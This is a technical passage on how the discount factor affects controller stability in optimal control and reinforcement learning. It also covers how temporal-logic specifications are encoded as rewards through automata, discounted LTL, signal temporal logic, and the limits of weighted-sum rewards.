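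Convergence guarantees for learning have the same gap. Zhu and colleagues prove that their method converges to the optimal controller from any "admissible" starting policy, meaning one for which all eigenvalues of √γF lie inside the unit circle. This condition ensures finite cost but not stability. On the doubling plant with γ = 0.2, the optimal controller it converges to multiplies the state by 1.38 at each step.

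### When raising γ makes things worse

A plant that is stable without control can become unstable as γ rises from zero. Suppose each input moves the output one step later, and then moves it twice as far in the opposite direction the step after that:

yₜ₊₁ = uₜ − 2uₜ₋₁

Let each step cost y² + 0.08u². The state consists of the current output and the last input. If the controller does nothing, the output is zero within two steps. The optimal policy makes each input a fixed multiple of the one before, and this multiple depends on γ:

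| γ | Each input divided by the one before | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.73 | yes |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | yes |

The optimal controller is unstable exactly when γ is between 0.1 and 0.4. When γ is close to zero, future errors have almost no weight, so the controller barely acts. In the unstable range, the next error has enough weight that the controller cancels much of the last input's after-effect with a new, larger input. That input has an even larger after-effect, but it comes one step later and so counts for less. Above 0.4, later errors have enough weight that postponing the error this way no longer lowers the discounted total.

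This can also happen without delayed side effects of that size. For another two-dimensional linear system, with weights of 2 and 3 on the squared states and 5 on the squared input, the optimal closed loop is unstable for γ from 0.02 to 0.12 and stable for γ below or above that range. A designer who tried γ = 0.01 and then γ = 0.1 would see the loop become unstable, and might wrongly conclude that γ should stay small.

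Changing the reward weights does not reliably make the controller stable. On the doubling plant, raising the weight on squared error from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold for γ from 1/3 to 1/7. But on the plant with the after-effect, raising the error weight relative to the input weight widens the unstable range of γ, which approaches 0 to 0.5 as the input weight goes to zero. There is no unstable range if the input weight is above 0.125.

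### How large γ has to be

With a linear model, the designer can solve the Riccati equation and check the eigenvalues directly. For nonlinear plants, the usual tool is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If such a function exists, the target is asymptotically stable.

The optimal cost V is a natural candidate. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets V equal to the cost ℓ of the current step plus γ times V at the next state, under the best input. Rearranging gives

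V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ) = [(1 − γ)V(xₜ) − ℓ(xₜ, uₜ)]/γ

so V falls whenever (1 − γ)V is less than the cost of the current step. Suppose V is never more than C times the part of the step cost that depends on the state. Then the optimal controller is stable if

γ > 1 − 1/C

as Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022) show in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. Put differently, 1/(1 − γ), the sum of all the discount weights, must exceed C. A plant that is expensive to bring to its target has a large C and needs a γ closer to 1.

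Such conditions are safe but can be very cautious. The undiscounted optimal cost of the doubling plant is 4.24x², so C = 4.24 works for every γ. The ranges that different methods certify for this plant are:

| Method | Certified range of γ |
|---|---|
| Postoyan and colleagues | above 0.809 |
| Granzotto's bound, 1 − 1/C | above 0.764 |
| Long and colleagues, looking two steps ahead | above 0.623 |
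| Exact calculation | above 0.333 |

Granzotto's bound also lowers the required discount factor for a nonlinear system with three states, from 0.815 to 0.773. It is still far from exact on the doubling plant because it includes only the state's part of the step cost. Adding the input's cost to the inequality gives the exact threshold of 1/3.

Long and colleagues relax the requirement that the Lyapunov function fall at every step. It may rise temporarily as long as its weighted average over the next few steps is lower than its current value. Their bound approaches 1/3 as the number of steps grows. They use the same idea to certify trained neural policies.

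The gap between the discount factors a test certifies and those that actually give stability can be even wider. For the system that is unstable when γ is between 0.02 and 0.12, an older test based on the optimal cost certifies stability only for γ from 0.97 to 1. A newer test certifies it from 0.30 to 1, and an exact condition recovers both stable ranges. Failing a cautious test is therefore weak evidence that a controller is unstable, and relying on one may lead a designer to choose γ = 0.97 when 0.3 would have been enough.

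Any threshold also depends on the sampling rate, because γ applies per step, not per second. If a controller samples the doubling plant ten times as often and holds each input constant between samples, the exact threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.87. A value of γ that keeps a slow controller stable can therefore be too low for a fast one, even with the same plant and step cost.

### Stability as "eventually always near the target"

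Let *near* be the proposition that the state is within some chosen distance δ of the target. If a controller is asymptotically stable, its runs satisfy the persistence specification ◇□*near* for every positive δ. (Stability requires a little more, because it also limits how far the state can stray before it settles.)

On the doubling plant with γ = 0.2, the optimal controller satisfies the specification with probability zero from every starting state except the target. The cost and the specification both express the goal of bringing x to zero, so the conflict between them comes from discounting alone.

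At this γ, linear controllers that satisfy the specification can bring the discounted cost from x = 1 arbitrarily close to 2.5, which is 12% above the optimum of 2.24. They cannot reach 2.5, because the factor per step would then be exactly 1. There is therefore no best stable controller, and those with costs closest to 2.5 settle extremely slowly. A controller with a factor of 0.9 has a discounted cost of 2.64, which is 18% above the optimum.

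Postoyan and colleagues proved a weaker but more general guarantee for nonlinear plants, which Postoyan (2021) summarises in *Dynamical systems controlled by value iteration*. The designer first chooses a tolerance δ and a bounded set of starting states. Under suitable stabilisability and detectability conditions, there is then a threshold below 1 such that, for any larger γ, the optimal controller brings the state within δ of the target and keeps it there, so every run from the chosen set satisfies ◇□*near*. The state need not converge to the target itself, and a smaller δ may require a larger γ.

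Random disturbances weaken the guarantee further because they can push the plant away after it has settled. In *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove recurrence instead, again by adjusting γ. Recurrence means that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target, which corresponds to □◇*near*.

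In these results, raising γ resolves the conflict because the cost is lowest at the target. It would not help the patrol robot, whose reward for resting conflicts with the patrol specification at every γ.

### Reasons for a smaller γ

The main argument for a smaller γ is that it makes learning easier. Westenbroek and colleagues point out that problems with large discount factors often require vast amounts of data and careful tuning, but that the usual penalty on distance from a reference produces a stable controller only when γ is large.

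A discount factor γ close to 1 can make the optimal cost harder to compute. Value iteration starts with a guess of this cost and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to it. The standard error bound shrinks by a factor of γ in each round, so reducing the bound a thousandfold takes about 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 690 at γ = 0.99. Approximation errors can also accumulate, and standard bounds on their effect grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

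Granzotto simulated an inverted pendulum with a controller that used approximate value iteration on a grid of states, and tried 1,000 combinations of γ and the number of steps the controller planned ahead. A combination passed if the pendulum got close to upright within 11 steps and stayed there for at least 40. Only combinations with a large enough γ and a long enough planning horizon passed. On a slightly coarser grid, however, results got worse when γ was too close to 1 and the horizon too long.

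The theoretical part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because the bounds that diverge as γ approaches 1 are for control problems in general. Postoyan presents a bound on the error from stopping value iteration early that does not diverge if the plant is stabilisable and detectable. This bound assumes a known model and exact calculations, though, so it does not show that learning from data is equally easy.

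A larger γ also leaves more room for an imperfect policy. Westenbroek and colleagues show that a policy is still stable if its extra cost, divided by the state's part of the step cost, stays below 1/(1 − γ) − C. On the doubling plant, a policy can cost up to 23% more than the optimum at γ = 0.8 and still be guaranteed to be stable. At γ = 0.99, it can cost more than twenty times the optimum. If γ is just above the threshold, a small learning error can make the controller unstable.

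Even with a large γ, a learner can solve the Bellman equation without finding the optimal cost. At γ = 0.5, the Riccati equation for the doubling plant has a second root, P = −0.56, and the resulting controller multiplies the state by 2.78 per step. You et al. prove that undiscounted linear problems with n states have at least as many solutions as there are ways to choose n items from 2n, and that only one of them gives a stable loop. With discounting, at most one does. They also find that learning methods based on the Bellman equation can converge to the unstable solutions. Because a sum of squared errors cannot be negative, they use a neural network that can represent only positive costs, which rules out the unstable solutions for linear systems.

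With a small γ, even poor policies can have a finite cost, which is useful early in training. On the doubling plant, doing nothing has a finite cost only for γ below 0.25. A learner can start with γ in that range and raise it as the policy improves, as long as the final γ is well above the stability threshold. The final γ also affects how large penalties must be when one reward combines several objectives.

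### Keeping γ small and the loop stable

If γ has to stay small, a designer with a linear model can look for a near-optimal controller that is stable. One method chooses a stable feedback gain that minimises an upper bound on the discounted cost. Another chooses a stable gain as close as possible to the optimal one, and keeps the optimal gain when it is already stable.

On the two-dimensional system with the unstable range from 0.02 to 0.12, the closest-gain method gives a cost less than 0.1% above the optimum for every γ, while minimising the upper bound gives a cost up to 30% above it. The increase cannot be kept this small on every plant. On the doubling plant at γ = 0.2, every stable linear controller has a cost at least 12% above the optimum.

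The designer can also start from a stable controller and improve it gradually. Ordinary policy iteration calculates the cost of the current controller and then switches to the best input for that cost, which may make the loop unstable. A modified version moves only part of the way to the new gain, with a step small enough to keep the loop stable, and the discounted cost never rises between rounds. At γ = 0.1 on the same two-dimensional system, the modified version came very close to the optimal cost but could not reach it, because the optimal controller makes the loop unstable. All three methods need the matrices A and B.

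Westenbroek and colleagues instead change the cost so that a small γ is enough. They start with a control Lyapunov function W, an energy-like function that some available input can always reduce, and add its change W(xₜ₊₁) − W(xₜ) to the cost of each step. With γ = 1, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With γ = 0, the controller chooses the input that best balances reducing W against input cost.

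For the doubling plant at γ = 0.2, adding the change in x² to the stage cost reduces the factor by which the state is multiplied each step from 1.38 to 0.81. Adding the change in 4x² instead reduces it to 0.40, close to the undiscounted optimum of 0.38. For the plant with the after-effect, W has to include the last input as well as the output. With W = yₜ² + 5uₜ₋₁², each input at γ = 0.2 is 0.35 times the one before, instead of 1.15 times.

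They also tested the method on hardware, starting from model-based controllers or cost estimates. A cart learned to swing up and balance a pole robustly from a single 10-second run, with W taken from a cost estimated in simulation. A four-legged robot learned to track its commands precisely from five minutes of data, although its W came from a very crude linear model. In simulated benchmarks, learning a stable policy took orders of magnitude less data with their costs than with standard ones. A rough W can therefore help more than increasing γ further, but the worse the approximation, the larger γ must be to correct it.

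## Writing a temporal-logic specification as a reward

If the patrol robot is rewarded only for resting, no discount factor will make it patrol. It needs a second reward, derived from the patrol formula □◇*room1* ∧ □◇*room2*. No finite part of a run can determine whether this formula holds, so the usual solution is to translate it into an automaton, run the automaton alongside the robot, and give a small reward whenever the automaton registers progress.

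### From formula to automaton

A Büchi automaton has a finite set of states, some of which are accepting. It reads the labels of a run one by one, and each label determines its next state. It accepts the run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. The patrol formula needs three states:

| Current state | Next state after *room1* | After *room2* | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: room 1 is due | B | A | A |
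| B: room 2 is due | B | C | B |
| C: round complete (accepting) | B | A | A |

Suppose the robot starts in room 1 and drives back and forth through the wide hall, taking four steps each way. The automaton starts in A and then moves as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room in the label | 1 | – | – | – | 2 | – | – | – | 1 | – |
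| State after reading it | B | B | B | B | C | A | A | A | B | B |

The automaton reaches C at steps 4, 12, 20 and so on, so it accepts the run. If the robot instead stays in room 1 from step 8 onward, the automaton stays in B forever and rejects the run, even though it visited C once.

To include the safety specification □¬*wall*, the designer adds a trap, a non-accepting state that the automaton enters on any label that contains *wall* and can never leave.

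Checking a persistence specification such as ◇□*room1* requires identifying when the robot's final stay in room 1 begins, which depends on the future. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) solves this with a jump that reads no label. The automaton stays in a non-accepting state until the policy chooses to jump to an accepting one. After the jump, the robot must stay in room 1, because any label without *room1* leads to the trap. If the robot leaves, the policy cannot undo the jump during that run, but the learner can jump at a better time in the next episode.

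Every LTL formula has an equivalent LDBA, which programs such as Rabinizer 4 can construct automatically. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### The product MDP

Each state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q is a state of the automaton. An ordinary action moves the robot with the original probabilities, and the automaton then reads the label. A jump is an extra action that changes only q.

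In the wide hall, the automaton state provides the memory the policy needs. The robot drives to room 2 if the automaton is in B and to room 1 if it is in A, so a policy on the product MDP can depend only on the current state. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a known theorem that if a memoryless policy maximises the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often in the product, the corresponding finite-memory policy maximises the probability of satisfying the specification in the original MDP.

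The learner only has to store the current automaton state and update it after each label, without constructing the product or knowing its transition probabilities. But it still has to learn what to do in every pair of environment and automaton states it may encounter. In one test problem, a robot on a 20-cell grid checks on a baby, returns to its charger, and alerts an adult if the baby wakes up. The automaton has 47 states, so the product has 940.

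### A reward for accepting states

The simplest reward would be 1 for each accepting visit, with an ordinary discount factor, but it can favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the specification. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of never making one but otherwise makes one at every step. The second policy earns more reward, an average of 0.5 per step against 0.1, although it satisfies the specification with probability 0.5 and the first does so with probability 1.

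Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues avoid this by making both the reward and the discount depend on the state. In the notation that Bozkurt and colleagues adopted in 2021, the scheme has a single small parameter r:

| Product state | Reward | Discount on later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | r | 1 − r |
| Not accepting | 0 | 1 − r² |

The return is r + (1 − r)G′ in an accepting state and (1 − r²)G′ in any other state, where G′ is the return from the next step.

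To see why this works, first suppose that there is no discount outside accepting states. A run with n accepting visits then earns

r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + … = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A run that satisfies the formula makes infinitely many visits, so its return is exactly 1 for any r. A run that violates the formula makes only a finite number of visits, n, so its return is at most nr, which goes to 0 as r does. The expected return therefore approaches the satisfaction probability as r goes to 0.

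The discount of 1 − r² helps the learner correct value estimates that are too high. Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, estimates the value of each action in each state from its estimate for the next state. Suppose all estimates start at 1 and the robot is in a part of the product with no accepting states. Without a discount, each update would replace an estimate of 1 with another 1, so the estimates would never fall. The discount makes them shrink towards the correct value of 0. Crossing m non-accepting states reduces the return by a fraction of about mr², which becomes negligible compared with r as r goes to 0.

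For a pure safety specification, every state outside the trap is accepting. A run that stays safe forever has a return of 1, and one that enters the trap after n steps has a return of 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

### How small r has to be

In practice r is not zero, so the value differs from the satisfaction probability. Consider a run that visits an accepting state once every k steps, starting with a visit. Its value V satisfies V = r + (1 − r)(1 − r²)ᵏ⁻¹V, which gives

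V = r / [1 − (1 − r)(1 − r²)ᵏ⁻¹] ≈ 1/[1 + (k − 1)r]

| Steps per visit | r = 0.01 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

All of these runs satisfy the formula, so every entry would ideally be 1. With a fixed r, faster cycles get higher values, even though the formula doesn't distinguish cycles by speed. To keep the value above about 0.9, r has to be less than about 1/(10k).

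This bias can make the learner choose a worse policy. Suppose one policy is certain to complete a cycle every 100 steps, while another has a 60% chance of completing one every 10 steps and a 40% chance of never reaching an accepting state. At r = 0.01, the certain policy has a value of 0.51 and the risky one 0.55, so the learner chooses the risky policy. At r = 0.001, the values are 0.91 and 0.59, and the learner chooses the certain policy.

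The value can also be higher than the satisfaction probability, because a run keeps the rewards it earned before it failed. Suppose the patrol robot's formula includes □¬*wall* and the robot drives through the narrow hall without pause. It will eventually scrape the wall, so its satisfaction probability is 0. But starting from a completed round, its value is 0.33 at r = 0.01, 0.05 at r = 0.001 and 0.005 at r = 0.0001. The wide hall has a value of at least 0.94 at each of these settings, so the learner still picks the correct hall in this example.

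For a finite MDP, Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every sufficiently small r gives the right policy. How small r must be depends on the smallest gap between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies, which in turn depends on transition probabilities that the learner is not given. A designer can train again with a smaller r and see whether the policy changes, but an unchanged policy does not prove that r was small enough.

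Making r very small slows learning. A run collects 63% of its total return only after about 1/r accepting visits. With one visit every 100 steps, that takes 10,000 steps at r = 0.01 and 100,000 at r = 0.001. Wrong value estimates in dead ends also fade more slowly. With a discount of 1 − r², reducing such an estimate a thousandfold takes about 69,000 rounds of updates at r = 0.01 and 6.9 million at r = 0.001. Starting all estimates at 0 avoids this second delay.

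In their experiments, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues used r = 0.01, a discount of 0.99999 outside accepting states, and 100,000 episodes. In one task, a robot that sometimes slipped sideways had to settle in one of several safe cells without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route had a 20% risk of slipping into an unsafe cell, and the robot learned a route with practically no risk. The estimated probabilities were least accurate next to unsafe cells, where the return was close to either 1 or 0 and so varied a lot between episodes.

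### Two other reward designs

Hahn and colleagues also use LDBAs, but they replace the special discounts with a random ending. At each accepting transition, the run moves with probability 1 − ζ to an extra state, the sink, which is the only source of reward. A run that keeps making accepting transitions is certain to reach the sink, whether its cycle takes 10 steps or 100, so the reward does not favour fast cycles. However, a run that makes many accepting transitions and then no more may also reach it. With ζ = 0.5 and 20 such transitions, it misses the sink only about once in a million times. In a test with a decoy of this kind, Q-learning gave the decoy as high a value as the right choice when ζ was low, and correctly estimated the decoy's value as 0 only at ζ = 0.9999, although in theory any ζ between 0 and 1 is valid when some policy satisfies the formula with certainty. On 21 small models,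 the learned probabilities agreed with those computed from the known transition probabilities. Without discounting, value estimates in dead ends can still reinforce each other.

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) uses an automaton with several accepting sets, each of which the run must visit infinitely often. The method keeps a list of the sets still to be visited, called the accepting frontier. When the robot visits a set on the list, it earns a reward and the set is removed. The list refills once the robot has visited every set. For the patrol formula, each room can have its own set, so the robot earns a reward every four steps in the wide hall instead of every eight, and earns nothing more by staying in one room. Discounting applies only to rewarded steps, and the optimal policy maximises the satisfaction probability if the discount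 factor is close enough to 1. The method also works with neural networks and continuous states, but the guarantee does not cover the networks' approximations.

For the frontier's reward to be Markov, the state must determine which sets are due. An automaton with only one state for "in neither room" would not distinguish which room is next, although Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that the automaton's state always determines which sets are due. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) adds a record of past visits to the automaton. Other work, including *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), avoids discounting by using the long-run average reward.

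The choice of automaton also matters. Earlier reward designs used Rabin automata, which need no jumps but can have several alternative conditions for accepting a run. These designs rewarded only one of the conditions. Hahn and colleagues give an example in which a robot's first move takes it at random to one of two cells, and staying in either satisfies the formula. If only one cell earns a reward, the robot leaves the other and risks entering a forbidden cell. With even odds for each move, the probability that the robot satisfies the formula falls from 1 to 2/3.

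### Why LTL has no sample guarantee

All these guarantees hold for a small enough r, or a ζ or discount close enough to 1, and none of them bounds how much data the learner needs. Such bounds exist for ordinary discounted rewards. A probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithm limits how often the learner can output a policy that is not near-optimal. The limit holds with a chosen probability and depends on the number of states and actions, the objective and the required accuracy, but not on the transition probabilities.

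No such algorithm exists for LTL in general. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an example that has one safe state and two actions. The specification requires the system to stay in the safe state forever. One action always keeps it there, while the other has a tiny probability δ of making it leave permanently. The learner does not know which action is which.

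If δ is one in a million, the learner can try each action 10,000 times and still have a 99% chance of seeing no failure. Yet always choosing the safe action satisfies the specification with probability 1, and always choosing the other satisfies it with probability 0. For any fixed number of samples, δ can be small enough that the learner is unlikely to detect this difference.

The specification reward does not solve this problem. With r = 0.01, always choosing the risky action has a value of 0.9999, so the learner treats the two actions as almost equally good. At a fixed r, the learner solves an ordinary discounted problem, so the usual sample guarantees hold for the discounted value but not for the satisfaction probability.

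Extra knowledge, such as a lower bound on transition probabilities, can restore a guarantee. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 10,000 tries of an action without a failure are strong evidence that it is safe. But such a bound may be hard to justify for a physical robot.

### What discounted LTL gives up

The other option is to change the logic. Discounted LTL attaches a factor λ below 1 to each temporal operator and gives every run a score from 0 to 1:

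- "Eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- "Always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never does.

With λ = 0.99, reaching room 2 at step 10 scores 0.90, and reaching it at step 100 scores 0.37. Two runs that are identical for the first T steps can differ in score by at most λᵀ, so a learner needs to look only 459 steps ahead to get within 0.01 of the right score. This makes the task a finite problem, which Alur and colleagues use to prove that a PAC algorithm exists. Their construction stores the whole history of labels, which makes it more useful as a proof than as a practical method.

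The drawback of discounting is that distant failures barely affect the score. A robot that first hits the wall at step 1,000 scores 0.99996 on "always avoid the wall". For recurrence, a distant failure may not change the score at all. On □◇*room2*, with λ = 0.99 on both operators, a robot that drives back and forth through the wide hall forever scores 0.935. A robot that does this for 1,000 steps and then never visits room 2 again gets the same score. The score depends on the worst gap between visits, with later gaps discounted, so the endless gap after step 1,000 counts for less than an ordinary gap near the start.

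Discounting can also create compromises that ordinary LTL does not have. For example, no run can satisfy both "always p" and "eventually not p" in ordinary LTL. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, a system that can choose when to leave p does best by staying for about 69 steps, because the two scores are then almost equal. When operators have different discount factors, the optimal policy may need unlimited memory.

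If all operators in a formula have the same λ, finite memory is enough. Alur and colleagues show how to turn any such formula into a reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs a reward at each step. The discounted sum of these rewards equals the formula's score, so any standard learner can maximise it. This works well when early behaviour matters most, but less well for a robot that has to patrol indefinitely.

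A fixed time horizon also restores sample guarantees, but it removes the distinction between recurrence (□◇p) and persistence (◇□p). On a finite run, both mean only that p holds at the last step.

### Signal temporal logic

LTL labels are either true or false, so a robot that misses the wall by a millimetre gets the same label as one that misses it by a metre. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses inequalities on measured quantities instead, and can put time limits on its operators. For the robot that parks on a mark one metre ahead, with x as its position, a designer could write

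□[0,9](x ≤ 1.1) ∧ □[4,9](abs(x − 1) ≤ 0.05)

This limits overshoot to 10 cm and requires the robot to settle within 5 cm of the mark by step 4. A robustness score measures by how much a run satisfies or violates such a formula:

| Part of the formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| An inequality μ ≥ 0 | the value of μ |
| "Not" | the score with its sign reversed |
| "And" | the lower of the two scores |
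| "Always" | the lowest score in the time window |
| "Eventually" | the highest score in the time window |

The fast response from the earlier comparison peaks at 1.3 metres and is still 20 cm from the target at step 5. It scores −0.2 for overshoot and −0.15 for settling, so its robustness is −0.2. The slow response scores 0.1 and 0.05, so its robustness is 0.05, and it would still satisfy the formula if every position shifted by up to 5 cm. Robustness therefore captures peak overshoot and a settling deadline directly.

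But robustness is a poor reward for reinforcement learning because it depends on the whole run. Once the robot has overshot by 30 cm, nothing it does later can raise the score above −0.2, and the robot cannot tell from its current position that it overshot. A designer can add past states to the current one, but for long time windows the combined state becomes too large to learn from.

Average robustness can also rank a controller that often fails above one that always succeeds. A controller that succeeds by 1 m in half its runs and fails by 20 cm in the other half has an average robustness of 40 cm, compared with 5 cm for a controller that always succeeds by that margin. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, maximise the satisfaction probability and use average robustness only to evaluate the result.

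### Soft labels and differentiable simulation

Graded predicates can also help with ordinary LTL, where rewards are often too rare to guide learning. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) illustrates the problem with a car that brakes from 10 metres per second. The car must stop in a parking area without entering the grass beyond it, and it succeeds only if its deceleration is between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared. The return is nearly flat over most other values, so a small change in braking gives the learner little information about whether to brake harder or more gently.

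One approach replaces each true-or-false label with a probability. If a proposition is true when g(s) > 0, its soft label is 1/(1 + exp(−g(s))), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as g(s) increases. The automaton then has a probability of being in each of its states, and the reward is r times the total probability of the accepting states. With a differentiable simulator, the learner can calculate how a small change in each action would change the return.

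The experiments used a cart with a pole and three simulated legged robots, with formulas that combined safety, recurrence and a sequence of goals. On the cart task, two algorithms that use the simulator's gradients reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Of two standard algorithms that don't use these gradients, one failed in all five training runs and the other in one of five, even after 100 million steps. When the gradient-based algorithms had to use the original true-or-false rewards, they mostly did worse than the standard ones, so the improvement depended on the soft labels.

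Soft labels add an error bounded by ρ/(ρ + r), where ρ is the probability that they misjudge every proposition at once. At r = 0.01, the bound is 0.5 for ρ = 0.01 and about 0.01 for ρ = 0.0001, so a smaller r requires sharper labels. The bound may be too optimistic when a single wrong label, such as *wall*, can change the outcome. The results are returns, not measured satisfaction rates. The method also needs a differentiable simulator, which limits where engineers can use it.

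Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai apply soft labels to STL, using a reward machine that has clocks as well as automaton states. If the formula requires the robot to return to a region within one second of leaving it, each departure starts a new clock, and the corresponding part of the automaton enters a trap state if the robot is late. The machine stores only these clocks and the probabilities of the automaton states, not the full history. It uses the same reward r and discounts, 1 − r and 1 − r². In simulated tasks with long time horizons, agents trained with this method learned faster and satisfied the formulas more often than agents trained with robustness as the reward.

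Its guarantee is weaker than the one for LTL. A policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with certainty, but that return requires every part of the automaton to be in an accepting state at every step. A patrol with gaps between accepting visits cannot reach a return of 1, however reliable the patrol is. The number of clocks can also grow without limit, so the designer must cap it, and any clock beyond the cap counts as a failure.

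## When a weighted sum of the objectives fails

A designer has two rewards for the same controller, a QoC reward for performance and a specification reward for progress on the formula. The common shortcut is to weight the specification reward, add it to the QoC reward, and train an ordinary learner on the sum with one discount factor. For a recurrence specification, there may be no weight that produces the intended behaviour.

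### All or nothing

Bozkurt and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a two-state example. In s₀ the controller earns a QoC reward of 1 per step, and it can stay there or move to s₁. In s₁ it earns nothing. Suppose the only move from s₁ is back to s₀. The specification is □◇b, where b holds only in s₁, so the controller must visit s₁ infinitely often. A sensible controller would stay in s₀ most of the time but keep returning to s₁.

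Now add a bonus c for each step in s₁. A visit at step t replaces a reward of 1 with a reward of c, so it changes the discounted total by γᵗ(c − 1). For a run that starts in s₀, the total is

1/(1 − γ) + (c − 1)D

where D is the sum of γᵗ over all visits to s₁. If c is below 1, every visit lowers the total and the learner never visits s₁. If c is above 1, every visit raises the total and the learner goes there every second step, which is as often as it can. The threshold is 1 for every γ. With γ = 0.99, the totals are:

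| Visits to s₁ | QoC return | Total with c = 0.9 | Total with c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Every 100 steps | 99.42 | 99.94 | 100.06 |
| Every 10 steps | 90.45 | 99.04 | 100.96 |
| Every 2 steps | 50.25 | 95.03 | 104.97 |

Visiting every 100 steps would reduce the QoC return by less than 1%, but it is not the best choice in either of the last two columns. At exactly c = 1, all policies have the same total, so maximizing the total does not favor visiting every 100 steps over the other policies.

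Weights work better when the terms are graded. With squared error and input effort, each further reduction in error is worth less than the one before, so the learner settles on a compromise that shifts smoothly with the weight. In the example here, every visit at a given step has the same penalty and bonus, so if one visit is worthwhile, all of them are. More generally, an MDP with one reward and one discount factor always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. The example has only two such policies, "always stay" and "always go", and the sensible behaviour needs randomness or memory.

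A goal that the controller has to reach only once can have the same problem. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step until it docks, when it receives a final bonus B. With discount factor γ, docking at step t gives a discounted return of (1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ) + γᵗB. At γ = 0.99, the robot never docks if B is below 100 and docks at once if B is above 100. *PlatoLTL* (2026) notes that discounting a specification reward biases the policy towards earlier satisfaction. In the docking example, the discount acts as a soft deadline in this way only if B is above 100.

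A weighted sum can also fail without discounting. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) use long-run averages in a task with three regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored regions and as much time as possible in the third, where it can never stay for two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each region solves the task. If the weighted sum gives both monitored regions weights below 1, the agent spends half its time in the third region, which leaves too little time for the other two. If either weight is above 1, the agent spends all its time in the monitored region with the larger weight. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy is optimal.

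Splitting a specification into weighted parts can also fail. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) points out that maximising a weighted sum of the formulas' satisfaction probabilities differs from maximising the probability of satisfying them all together. Suppose one action achieves both of two goals with probability 0.4 and otherwise neither, while another always achieves exactly one of them, each with probability 0.5. If the weights add up to 1, the first action scores 0.4 and the second 0.5, so the weighted sum favours the second action even though it never achieves both goals.

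### Experiments with different weights

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues varied the weight λ on a specification reward and reported the two objectives separately in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024). Their agent moves around a flat world and must repeatedly visit a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one. It earns performance reward in small purple regions elsewhere. The agent also receives specification reward for partial progress through the specification's automaton.

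| Weight λ | Accepting visits per run | Performance reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

Doubling the weight from 100 to 200 did not help the agent satisfy the specification. Between 200 and 300, the agent began to complete its rounds and lost almost half its performance reward. Increasing the weight further had much less effect. The jump resembles the one in the two-state example, but it may be partly because the learner got stuck. When Shah and colleagues removed the reward for partial progress, the agent collected 103.4 in performance reward and made no accepting visits.

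The performance reward was still useful. An agent trained on the specification reward alone made 2.2 accepting visits and collected 27.4 in performance reward, while one trained on both rewards made 2.0 visits and collected 45.3. A weighted sum can therefore produce a policy that performs better and still carries out the task, if the designer finds a weight that works.

Two experiments show how hard it can be to find such a weight. In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025), a penalty weight one tenth of the value derived from the paper's theory led to more violations of the state constraints, while a weight ten times that value prevented violations but increased the total number of control actions. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk fast without tilting too far. Only one of the fixed-weight methods kept the robot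 within its limits throughout training. A method that recomputed the weights at every iteration matched the speed of a robot trained for speed alone, with almost no violations.

Even a well-chosen weight controls only an average. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in a survival game where forbidden acts, such as killing harmless animals, earn extra points. They tried five weights from 0.1 to 10 on the penalty for violations and compared the results with three other training methods. The four methods were indistinguishable on mean return and mean violations.

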